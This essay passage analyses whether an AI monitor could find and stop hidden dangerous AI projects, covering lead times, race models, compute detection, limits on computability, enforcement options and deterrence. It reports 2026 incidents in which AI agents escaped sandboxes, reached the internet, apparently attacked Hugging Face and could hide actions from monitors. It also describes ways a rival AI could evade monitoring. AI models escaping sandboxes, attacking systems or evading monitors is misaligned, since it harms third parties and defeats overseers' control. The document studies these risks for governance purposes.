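The four-month lag that Chan and colleagues cite comes from Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap grows to six months if the open model's central score has to be higher than the closed model's.

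Epoch thinks both figures may be too small. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best systems. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two. It also noted that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers who protect their questions often run open models through outside providers, which may make the models perform worse.

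Hacking ability needs its own figures because it would help a third party steal weights or evade a monitor. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the best open models perform about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Its tests of 2025 models showed a lag of six to ten months. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did as well as leading closed models from February on 70 short tasks. On longer simulated attacks against company networks, it got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI gives less weight to the longer tests because there were fewer of them, and the simulated networks had no defenders.

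AISI warned that these results do not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. A later test by British and American government institutes gives some reason to doubt that they will. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Decoder suggests distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, as a possible explanation. Open models seem to lag closed ones by several months, but the gap is not stable and depends on which skill is tested.

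If a dangerous capability followed the same pattern, a handful of companies would have it at first, and several months later an open release would let anyone with the hardware run it. Running a model costs far less than training one. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack, using 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with an open model from DeepSeek, compared with about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison. Thousands of copies doing AI research would cost much more than one simulated attack, so the monitor would not have to watch every hobbyist, but it would have to watch many more organisations than could have trained the model.

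### The monitor's time window

Let L be the monitor builder's lead over the next project able to produce a dangerous system, and let B be the time the builder needs to build, test and deploy the monitor. Both are measured from when the builder has AI good enough to make a monitor. The time window is W = L − B. If W is positive, the monitor has that long to find the next project and stop it before it finishes. If W is negative, the other project finishes before the monitor is deployed.

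Nobody knows L or B, but leads in today's market give some idea of the scale. Epoch AI tracked which model had the highest score on its index at each date. GPT-4 led for 352 days before losing first place in February 2024. From then until June 2026, seventeen models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks. The table gives W in weeks for several values of L and B. Thirteen weeks is about enough time for a long training run, with almost none left for testing.

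| Lead, L | B = 1 week | B = 13 weeks | B = 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0 | −12 | −25 |
| 7 weeks (median time at the top) | +6 | −6 | −19 |
| 17 weeks (the four-month lag of open models) | +16 | +4 | −9 |
| 50 weeks (GPT-4's time at the top) | +49 | +37 | +24 |

With a seven-week lead, even thirteen weeks of building would be too long. But time at the top is only a rough measure of L, and it can understate or overstate the lead. Epoch counts each model separately, so OpenAI's o1-mini and its successor o1 appear as leads of 96 and 98 days, although OpenAI held first place for more than six months. Epoch also treats any increase in score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, which makes leads look shorter. But a rival may have a better system for months before releasing it, so the real lead can be much shorter than the public one.

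The index also measures general ability, and the company in second place may be careful. The lead that matters for a monitor is the one over the next project that is both capable and unsafe. That lead could be years if the trailing developers are careful, or zero if the leader is also the most reckless.

AI that speeds up research would change B as well. A builder with such a system might write the monitor's software in days. Testing time would probably shrink less, since some faults show up only after a system has been running for a while, and a government might take weeks to agree to deploy the monitor.

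Karnofsky's 2011 guess of a week corresponds to W, which is why it seems to fit badly with these numbers. He was imagining that he had "just flipped on" the advisory AI he had described to Tallinn, so his week begins when the finished system is already running and its user trusts its advice. If a monitor needed only one week to secure its position, its builder would need L to be at least B plus a week. With a seven-week lead, the builder would have six weeks for building, testing and deployment. The guess also assumes that a good design is most of the work, but weapons need factories, and monitoring the world requires access to other people's computers.

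### Why a short lead invites less testing

The builder controls B much more than L, and testing is the easiest part of B to cut. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of the temptation to cut precautions. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each has some capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

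A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can match the leader by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. Overtaking would then be worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up gains by overtaking only if es is greater than Δ. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, with a maximum of 1, without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

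Suppose that complete precautions take ten months and the leader is three months ahead, so Δ is 0.3. If e is 1, the leader takes 30 per cent of the precautions and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Those precautions take exactly as long as its lead, so in terms of the time window, the leader cuts B until W is zero. If e is 0.5, the leader can take 60 per cent of the precautions. That needs six months, twice its lead, but the runner-up would rather let a fairly safe leader win than take a bigger risk itself. A negative W is therefore less alarming when the rival is not desperate to win.

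More teams make a close race more likely. In one model of such a race, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. This assumes that each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and that skipping all precautions can just make up for the largest possible difference in capability. The percentages are not forecasts, because the model leaves out governments, second chances and bargaining between teams. The relationship between a small lead and low safety seems more trustworthy than the percentages.

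Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same assumptions, the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 50 per cent if nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A monitor's builder, by contrast, could use an early version of the monitor to see exactly how close the rivals were. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. In their model, two firms can keep adjusting their speed in response to each other, whereas the teams in the earlier model choose once. Openness probably helps when rivals have time to respond to each other, but it may not in a final sprint.

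*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how the speed of development affects the chance of catastrophe. In the model, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common limit on the share of computing that goes to research, the transition takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's scenario, and he calls the numbers illustrative. Most of the danger in the model comes in the last three months, when a builder short of time would be cutting its tests.

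If only one company slows down in Gan's model, its rivals slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost. A careful monitor builder that spends longer on testing would give up much of its lead without making the others much safer. Publishing everything immediately would end the race, since nobody could get ahead, and would slow the companies to the coordinated pace. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late and also reach foreign rivals. The model has a fixed number of companies, so it leaves out the new builders that publication would create, which are the ones a monitor has to worry about.

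When governments take part in the race, officials rather than engineers may be the ones who accept the risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable, and that racing would encourage secrecy. A secret monitor project might keep its lead for longer, but fewer outsiders could check whether the monitor was safe.

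The monitor project could also shorten its own lead. In May 2011, Tallinn listed the pressures on groups with competing systems, including the pressure to sabotage one another, and Karnofsky agreed, especially about sabotage. Any rival that learned of a system designed to stop its work would have good reason to speed up, hide or attack first, even if it had been careful until then.

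## Finding a hidden project and recognising what it is

A hidden project still has to obtain computers, run them and employ people, all of which leaves traces. A monitor might learn from these traces that a warehouse on an industrial estate holds several thousand AI chips, but probably not whether the chips are training a self-improving AI, rendering a film or modelling proteins. A monitor that found every such warehouse but couldn't tell which one was dangerous would have to shut down many harmless businesses or leave the dangerous one running.

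Most of the detailed work on both problems comes from researchers who study how states could check one another's compliance with an AI treaty. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and groups them by the cooperation they need. A country can use five without the suspect's permission: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The other five depend on inspections or on chips with built-in tracking or reporting. A hidden third party has not agreed to either, so a monitor would have to rely on the first five unless it broke into other people's computers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) analyses possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Pessimistic assumptions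 also suit the monitor's case, because it is looking for people who do not want to be found.

### What a hidden project gives away

Chip sales are probably the most informative signal, because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, that three firms make the fast memory they need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. MIRI's researchers argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a classified government programme probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some stage. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace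 much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, however. The buildings Epoch has located hold only 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. Sales records also do not show who is using a chip. A third party can rent computing from a cloud company whose purchases are all in order, or use consumer graphics cards, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

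Other purchases can also help reveal a hidden project. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a sudden rise in a region's imports of AI hardware, beyond what its declared data centres need, and asking banks to flag unusual payments to chip makers. Banks already file such reports about suspected money laundering, and in the early 2010s one report led investigators to uncover an international bribery scheme and seize more than $100 million. These methods work best against buyers who stand out, and less well against shell companies, older chips already in the country, and established technology firms for which another few thousand chips is a routine order.

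Researchers usually measure a site's size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The chips run on electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and its transmission lines are visible even in public satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures show that smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

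| Size of site | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide with at least that much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | about 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100s | about 1 MW | air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100s | about 0.1 MW | ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

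The largest of these sites stands out because it has so much cooling for its size. It fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The smallest draws no more power than a mid-sized commercial customer, and there are millions of those. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 MW and may fail below that. They acknowledge that this figure rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out.

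Heat can fail to reveal a hidden data centre. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, but they also list building underground and cooling into a large body of water as ways to evade them. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, concluded that a monitor would be more likely to detect a large seabed data centre from the ships and shipyards involved in its construction or maintenance than from its heat once it was running. A monitor that started operating after construction ended would have missed its best chance to detect the site, unless it could reconstruct the work from archived images.

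People are harder to hide than machines, because they can talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and that Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Any of them could have reported a violation. The American financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, and three people who exposed the bank Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money shared $83 million. Staff can also reveal a project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. This kind of evidence is weaker in AI, because the leading companies already keep much of their research private.

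Baker and colleagues doubt that a small, loyal and closely watched team would leak, and they expect AI to reduce the number of people a project needs. They suggest that developers could train AIs that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. That would help against a project that rented its AI from a cooperative company. A project with its own copy of an open-weight model could retrain it not to refuse or report, although whoever retrained it might also talk.

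A project can avoid needing a single large building by spreading its training over many sites. Baker and colleagues think it would be hard to detect such a project with satellite images and inspections. Tracking every chip from the factory onwards would still work, as would relying on whistleblowers. The sites also have to exchange data, and encryption hides what they send but not how much or when. A monitor watching the main internet cables might notice a group of small sites sending each other large, regular bursts. But companies that back up data or distribute video also move large amounts on a schedule, and engineers keep finding ways to train models with less communication between sites.

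The hardest projects to detect are those that need little computing power, or no more than they already have. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly because checking smaller ones would intrude on ordinary computer owners. That threshold may be too high. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. An H100 chip peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At an average of 40 per cent of that speed, 1,000 of them would reach the treaty's limit in about 29 days, and 100 would reach it in under ten months. Nobody knows whether a run of that size could produce a dangerous self-improving AI, but any given size becomes more worrying each year as algorithms improve.

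Self-improvement might not involve a large training run. Suppose a company uses 20,000 chips to serve its customers and secretly moves 2,000 of them to a system that redesigns its own software. The company has bought nothing, hired nobody and drawn no extra power. Baker and colleagues treat this undeclared use of a declared data centre as a separate problem from hidden data centres. They propose comparing each site's electricity use with the work its owner reports, but they concede that the method is imprecise and best suited to cases where a small undeclared share would not matter.

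### How many would slip through

Combining the signals should help, because a project that avoids producing one may still produce another. But even a monitor that is likely to find any given project may well miss one of several. If there are five hidden projects and the monitor has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each, it has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of finding all five and a 41 per cent chance of missing at least one. To cut the chance of missing one to 5 per cent, it would need about a 99 per cent chance of finding each project.

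The projects' chances of escaping detection may not be independent. If all five relied on the same blind spot, they would all escape or all be caught. The chance that any escaped would be only 10 per cent, but if they did escape, the monitor would face five projects instead of one.

The 90 per cent also has to apply to the hiding place that a project chooses. Baker and colleagues point out that evaders will pick the route with the lowest chance of being caught, so the whole system is about as good as its weakest part. If a monitor found 99 per cent of secret data centres but only half of the secret projects inside known ones, developers would soon hide their projects in known data centres. Even a 50 per cent chance of discovery would deter some developers, but, as with the unilateralist's curse, the outcome would depend on those it did not deter.

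These figures also depend on how long a project takes, since finding it after it has finished is no use. Suppose the monitor has a 30 per cent chance each month of finding any given project. If the project takes six months, the monitor has an 88 per cent chance of finding it in time (1 − 0.7⁶), and at least one of five such projects escapes 47 per cent of the time. If AI research assistants cut the work to three months, the same monthly chance gives the monitor only a 66 per cent chance of finding each project in time, and at least one of the five escapes 88 per cent of the time.

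### From a building to its purpose

Once a monitor has found a site, it must work out what the computers there are doing. Baker and colleagues call this "a large leap" from knowing where the data centre is. Patterns in power use can show whether chips are developing an AI or running a finished one, but not which AI or what it is for. Baker and colleagues propose that owners declare their work in confidence. Inspectors would then rerun random segments of a training run on trusted computers to see whether they got the same result, or attach devices that sample the data passing between chips. The chips could also keep signed records of what they had run, but their current security features are probably not strong enough. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities reported in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technology.

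All of these checks compare an owner's claims with what the chips do, so they don't work on a hidden project, whose owner makes no claims. A monitor could still get inside such a project, physically or electronically. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace verification technology that does not yet exist. But greater access also exposes secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Harack's team works, says that an ideal scheme would let one side show that it was following the rules while both sides' most important secrets stayed safe. A monitor that read everyone's code would fall well short of this.

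Even with access, the monitor would have to pick out a few dangerous projects from a very large number of harmless ones. Suppose that 10,000 large computing jobs are running and two of them are dangerous. The monitor's test raises an alarm for 99 per cent of dangerous jobs and only 1 per cent of harmless ones. It would almost certainly catch both dangerous jobs, but it would also raise about 100 false alarms. If the monitor stopped every job that set off an alarm, about 100 of the roughly 102 jobs it stopped would be harmless.

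A second test can remove most of the false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it will usually flag both dangerous jobs and only one of the harmless ones. But two tests that examine the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. Any test that relied on size and secrecy would flag a drug company that secretly trained a large model on chemistry data to protect a patent. The 99 per cent accuracy is also likely to fall once people design projects to pass. And if the monitor lowered its size limit and watched 30,000 jobs, the first test alone would raise 300 false alarms, while the number of dangerous projects would perhaps still be two.

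Recent experience suggests that developers can be slow to notice what their own systems are doing. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI had designed the tests, ran the agents and could read its own records, so it had far more access than an outside monitor would have to a hidden project. Its staff may not have been looking for such an attack, and part of the delay may have been spent tracing it rather than noticing it. A monitor that read every record as it appeared might have taken minutes. Still, a week would be too long if an unsafe AI could copy itself to other people's machines on the first day.

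### What no program can decide

A more basic objection is that no monitor, however intelligent, could always tell a dangerous program from a safe one. The argument goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a predictor existed, somebody could write a program that ran the predictor on its own code and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

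*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021), argues that no checker can examine any program and always answer correctly whether running it would harm people. Suppose such a checker existed. For any calculation, someone could write a program that first carries out the calculation, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful. That program would cause harm only if the calculation stops, so the checker's answer would reveal whether it does. No method can determine this for every calculation, so the checker cannot exist.

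Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s, extends this limit from harm to any property of what programs do, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. A checker can always determine whether a program is longer than a thousand lines, because that depends only on the text, but it cannot always determine whether the program will ever print the word "yes". Alfonseca and colleagues add that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligent machine had arrived, because displaying superintelligence is also a property of what a program does.

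These results are certain, but they are about a checker that must be right about every possible program. Particular programs are often easy to judge, and some hard ones can be judged with enough effort. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of the "busy beaver" problem, which asks which very simple computer with a given number of internal states writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can solve it. When they wrote, mathematicians had a five-state candidate that ran for 47,176,870 steps, but they could not rule out about 40 others. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. This case could be solved even though the general problem cannot, but it took decades for machines far simpler than any AI.

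The proof also does not rule out a monitor that blocks every program it cannot prove safe. Such a monitor would never approve a harmful program if its definition of harm was right and its proofs were sound, but it would reject many harmless ones. Java already uses a similar approach. Before running a program, it checks that the code handles its data consistently, and rejects code that fails the check even if it would have run without trouble.

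Alfonseca and colleagues thought that formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, could not help. It works only for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, while a superintelligence that could tackle epidemics or poverty would need to take in the state of the whole world. That is a good reason to doubt that anybody could build a useful superintelligence and prove it harmless, but it matters less to a monitor whose purpose is to stop other people from building one. If such a monitor rejects too much, the drawback is economic and political. Nobody can currently prove that a large AI model has good aims, so a rule requiring proof would forbid all of them, including the monitor's own.

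A softer rule would require anyone running a project above a certain size to declare it and give evidence that it was safe. The monitor would stop any large undeclared project it found, and would not need to understand what the project did, because the failure to declare it would be reason enough. This avoids most of the computability problem for large projects. It does little for small ones, because a size limit low enough to cover a project with a hundred chips would require declarations from tens of thousands of ordinary businesses, and the monitor could not tell those that forgot to file from those with something to hide.

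The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy raises a broader objection in *On monitorability of AI* (2024), arguing that advanced AI systems are not monitorable. He defines monitorability as the ability to observe, understand and predict an AI's behaviour well enough to identify advanced capabilities and unsafe effects, and to intervene before they occur. He argues that a system's abilities can emerge unexpectedly from the interaction of many parts, even when the general trend of improvement is predictable, and that parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. He also argues that people react too slowly to supervise machines that act in fractions of a second.

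The point about reaction times does not apply to a machine monitor. Yampolskiy maintains that his conclusion holds for AI monitors too, but his reasons, complexity and surprise, depend on how capable the observer is. A chess master can foresee moves that surprise a beginner. His standard is also higher than necessary, since a monitor would only have to judge whether the risk was high enough to step in, not predict exactly what a system will be able to do. He also accepts that some capabilities may be predictable. His argument does count strongly against inspecting a project only once. A system that was harmless in March could acquire a dangerous ability in June without any new chips, staff or visible change, so the monitor would have to keep checking projects it had already approved.

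### How intelligent the monitor would have to be

Goertzel considered how his AI nanny would recognise a technology smarter than itself and stop it early. He answered that the nanny would be much smarter than people, and compared it to a friendly and highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. The chimps might try to build something dangerous, but the supervisor would understand what they were doing before they did.

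This comparison assumes that the supervisor can see the whole room. A monitor with a limited view would miss a good deal, however intelligent it was. Goertzel connected his proposed AI nanny to powerful surveillance systems, both online and in the physical world. When critics said that the technology would be too hard to build, he replied that surveillance was advancing quickly for other reasons. An intelligent monitor can partly make up for poor information, for example by linking an odd electricity bill to a missing shipment of chips. But it cannot recover a signal that nobody recorded, and recording nearly everything would mean mass surveillance.

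A monitor that can predict what other groups will do may also need to be capable of building advanced AI itself. In his 2011 exchange with Karnofsky, Tallinn argued that predicting a world full of intelligent agents is no easier than programming. To foresee how a group of skilled engineers would develop their system over the next six months, a monitor would need to follow their reasoning about it, and could probably write the system too. Some monitoring, such as counting chips and comparing electricity bills, requires less understanding. But judging an unfamiliar design from its code, without help from its builders, may take about as much understanding as inventing it. If so, a monitor good enough to recognise every dangerous project would also be able to improve itself, and its aims would matter as much as those of the projects it monitors.

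The comparison with chimps fails if a third party already has an AI as clever as the monitor. It might have stolen one, or used an open model that had caught up, as open models currently do within months. Goertzel acknowledged something like this when he discussed whether AIs would compete for power. He expected his nanny to face no equal "unless someone managed to sneak past its defenses" and build one. But his design makes that more likely over time. The nanny is strongly inhibited from raising its own intelligence quickly, for up to 200 years, and a hidden rival would have no such restraint, so even a lead as large as that of people over chimps could disappear.

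The monitor would still have advantages over a rival AI as capable as itself. It could run on far more computers, draw on records from the whole world and ask for help openly, while the rival had to stay small and hidden. But the rival would need only one gap in the monitoring, and it could spend longer on its disguise than the monitor could spend on any single site. If the rival were a copy of the model inside the monitor, the project could also show it the project's electricity bills and purchase records, ask whether they looked suspicious, and change any that did before the monitor saw them.

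## Stopping a project once it is found

If the monitor finds a hidden project and is fairly sure it is dangerous, what happens next depends on what the monitor, or the people it reports to, can do to the project's owners and machines. Nobody has yet had to stop a self-improving AI against its owner's will, so the times below are rough judgements.

| Response | Authority and reach it needs | Time to take effect | If the AI has copied itself elsewhere |
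|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | no permission, but somebody must listen | hours | owners of other machines can look for copies |
| Legal shutdown | a court or regulator with power over the project | days to months | works only in countries that cooperate |
| Cutting off power | the grid operator, or a government that can order it to act | hours to days | stops one site |
| Cutting off chips | the chip makers, or governments that control exports | months to years | little effect, since copies use chips that already exist |
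| Sabotage | a way into the project's systems, and usually a state's protection | possibly months to prepare, minutes to carry out | works on each copy the saboteur can reach |
| Military attack | a government willing to risk war | hours to weeks | destroys buildings, not copies |

### From a warning to an air strike

A warning might be enough to stop a developer that had overlooked a danger. It can also help outsiders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and those organisations could then check their own systems. But a determined developer would also learn from a warning that the monitor had found it, and might move its computers, hurry, or switch on an unfinished AI. A monitor that begins with a warning may lose the surprise that a raid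 or sabotage depends on.

Legal shutdown works where a state controls the territory and agrees that the project is dangerous. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) argues that only a powerful global government could enforce a worldwide ban on self-improving AI. The paper considers an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but concludes that it would need much tighter and faster control, including the power to use force, and would in effect be a world government for AI. It predicts little support for such an agency unless a spectacular accident happens first, such as an AI-driven virus that crashes hundreds of aircraft into nuclear power plants.

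Turchin and colleagues also suggest that military coalitions could enforce a ban in smaller countries, as a coalition did in Iraq in 2003. But that coalition invaded over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, and a monitor that raised many false alarms could lead governments into the same mistake.

Restricting chips is slow. Turchin and colleagues counted about 200 chip factories in the world. Closing all of them would stop the supply of new processors, but existing computers might be enough to build a dangerous AI. Cutting electricity to a suspect site is much quicker, although a site with its own generators could keep running for a while.

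Sabotage can be quick and secret, but preparing it usually takes a long time. Stuxnet, the computer virus that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably took years to develop and required detailed knowledge of the equipment. A monitor far better than people at hacking might do similar work in days, but it would still struggle to reach computers with no outside connection. Sabotage could also backfire, because a damaged training run might produce an AI with worse aims instead of no AI at all.

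At the extreme, Turchin and colleagues consider a nuclear attack on research centres, electronic equipment and power supplies. They also consider nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulses would destroy unshielded electronics over a wide area. The pulses would not kill people directly, but mass starvation could follow, because industry and fuel supplies depend on electronics. If civilisation recovered, it could build AI again, so even these attacks would probably only delay it. A conventional strike on one warehouse would do far less harm, but it would still be an attack on the country where the warehouse stood.

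Every response is harder once the AI has copied itself. In January 2021, police in eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to spread other malicious software. It was running again by November. If an escaped AI had copied itself to 1,000 machines, and the monitor had an independent 99 per cent chance of removing each copy, an average of ten copies would survive, and the chance of removing all 1,000 would be about 1 in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If each survivor made one new copy a day, there would be more than 1,000 again within a week. A large model needs a server with several AI chips, so it would have fewer places to hide than an ordinary virus, but the monitor would have to find nearly all the copies at once.

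### When the owner agrees to stop

Stopping a project is much easier with the owner's help, as several companies showed in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned run restarted on 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

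OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and blocked internet access before resuming training.

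In its statement, quoted by The Tribune, the company also said it had found no easy way onto the internet that its monitors would have missed. This does not rule out routes that take more effort. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

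OpenAI's 2026 pauses are good evidence that a leading company can halt its most important training and restart it without collapsing. OpenAI could do this because it knew where its models were running, had the passwords, and had the legal right to switch off its own computers. Its staff could also spend the pause repairing what had gone wrong. A monitor trying to stop an unwilling developer would have none of these advantages. It would have to find the machines and get into them, or persuade somebody else to cut their power, while the owner tried to prevent it. The owner could also restart elsewhere from a saved copy of the model. The pauses were short, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume, so they don't show how anyone could keep a project stopped.

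### From detection to action

Responding to a project whose developers won't stop voluntarily takes four stages. The monitor detects the project and confirms what it is, then somebody decides what to do and somebody does it. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gives a rough idea of how long governments take. An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites on 14 October, more than a month after the first missiles had arrived, and analysts recognised them the next day. President Kennedy learned of them on 16 October and announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and the blockade began on 24 October.

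Confirmation can take longer when the evidence is in computer records. OpenAI, for example, needed a week to trace the July attack to its own agents. This estimate therefore allows a week for confirmation, six days for a decision and two for action. If the monitor again has a 30 per cent chance each month of finding a given project, it has about an even chance of finding it within 60 days. With 60 days for detection, the whole response takes 75 days. If the monitor had standing permission to act and needed one day to confirm and act, the response would take 61 days.

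The deadline for stopping the project may be the end of the takeoff, or it may come earlier, when the AI first copies itself beyond its owner's machines. The table shows how many days the response has to spare, counting from the start of the takeoff and assuming that any escape happens a quarter of the way through.

| Takeoff | Deadline | Governments decide (75 days) | Monitor acts alone (61 days) |
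|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | end of takeoff, day 5 | −70 | −56 |
| 6 months | end of takeoff, day 180 | +105 | +119 |
| 6 months | first escape, day 45 | −30 | −16 |
| 2 years | end of takeoff, day 730 | +655 | +669 |
| 2 years | first escape, day 182 | +107 | +121 |

If a takeoff lasts days, the monitor can succeed only by acting before it starts. It would have to stop projects because of what they might become. The evidence against them would be weaker, so it would stop more harmless ones. If a takeoff lasts several months, the outcome depends on how early the AI escapes. A takeoff of years leaves time for a warning, a court case and perhaps a failed first attempt to stop the project. Evidence on the speed of AI research points more towards months or years than days, but it is too limited for a monitor's builder to rely on.

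Letting the monitor act alone saves only 14 of the 75 days, because detection takes up most of the time. If better surveillance cut detection to a week, the total would fall to 22 days. People would account for 15 of those days, so the pressure to leave them out would grow. But during those 15 days, somebody might notice that the suspect project belongs to a drug company protecting a patent.

### Deterrence between states

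The decision is hardest when the project belongs to a powerful government. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposed that states rely on deterrence. The paper called this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither side launches nuclear weapons because the other could still retaliate.

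Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that if a rival seemed about to gain a decisive advantage through AI, a state could covertly spoil the rival's training runs or, if that failed, physically damage its data centres. Knowing this, the rival would have less reason to try. They thought the world was already approaching this situation, and proposed that states make it more stable by telling each other in advance how they would escalate a response, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see something of what happens inside them.

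Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is a clear event, while AI development has no equally clear point at which a rival should respond. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the proposal in its current form does not meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence, which require one side to communicate a red line clearly and commit credibly to punishing anyone who crosses it. If the red line were AI doing most of a laboratory's research, a state could approach it in small steps and dispute each measurement. The rise in AI's share of Anthropic's research took months, and no single day of it would obviously have justified an attack.

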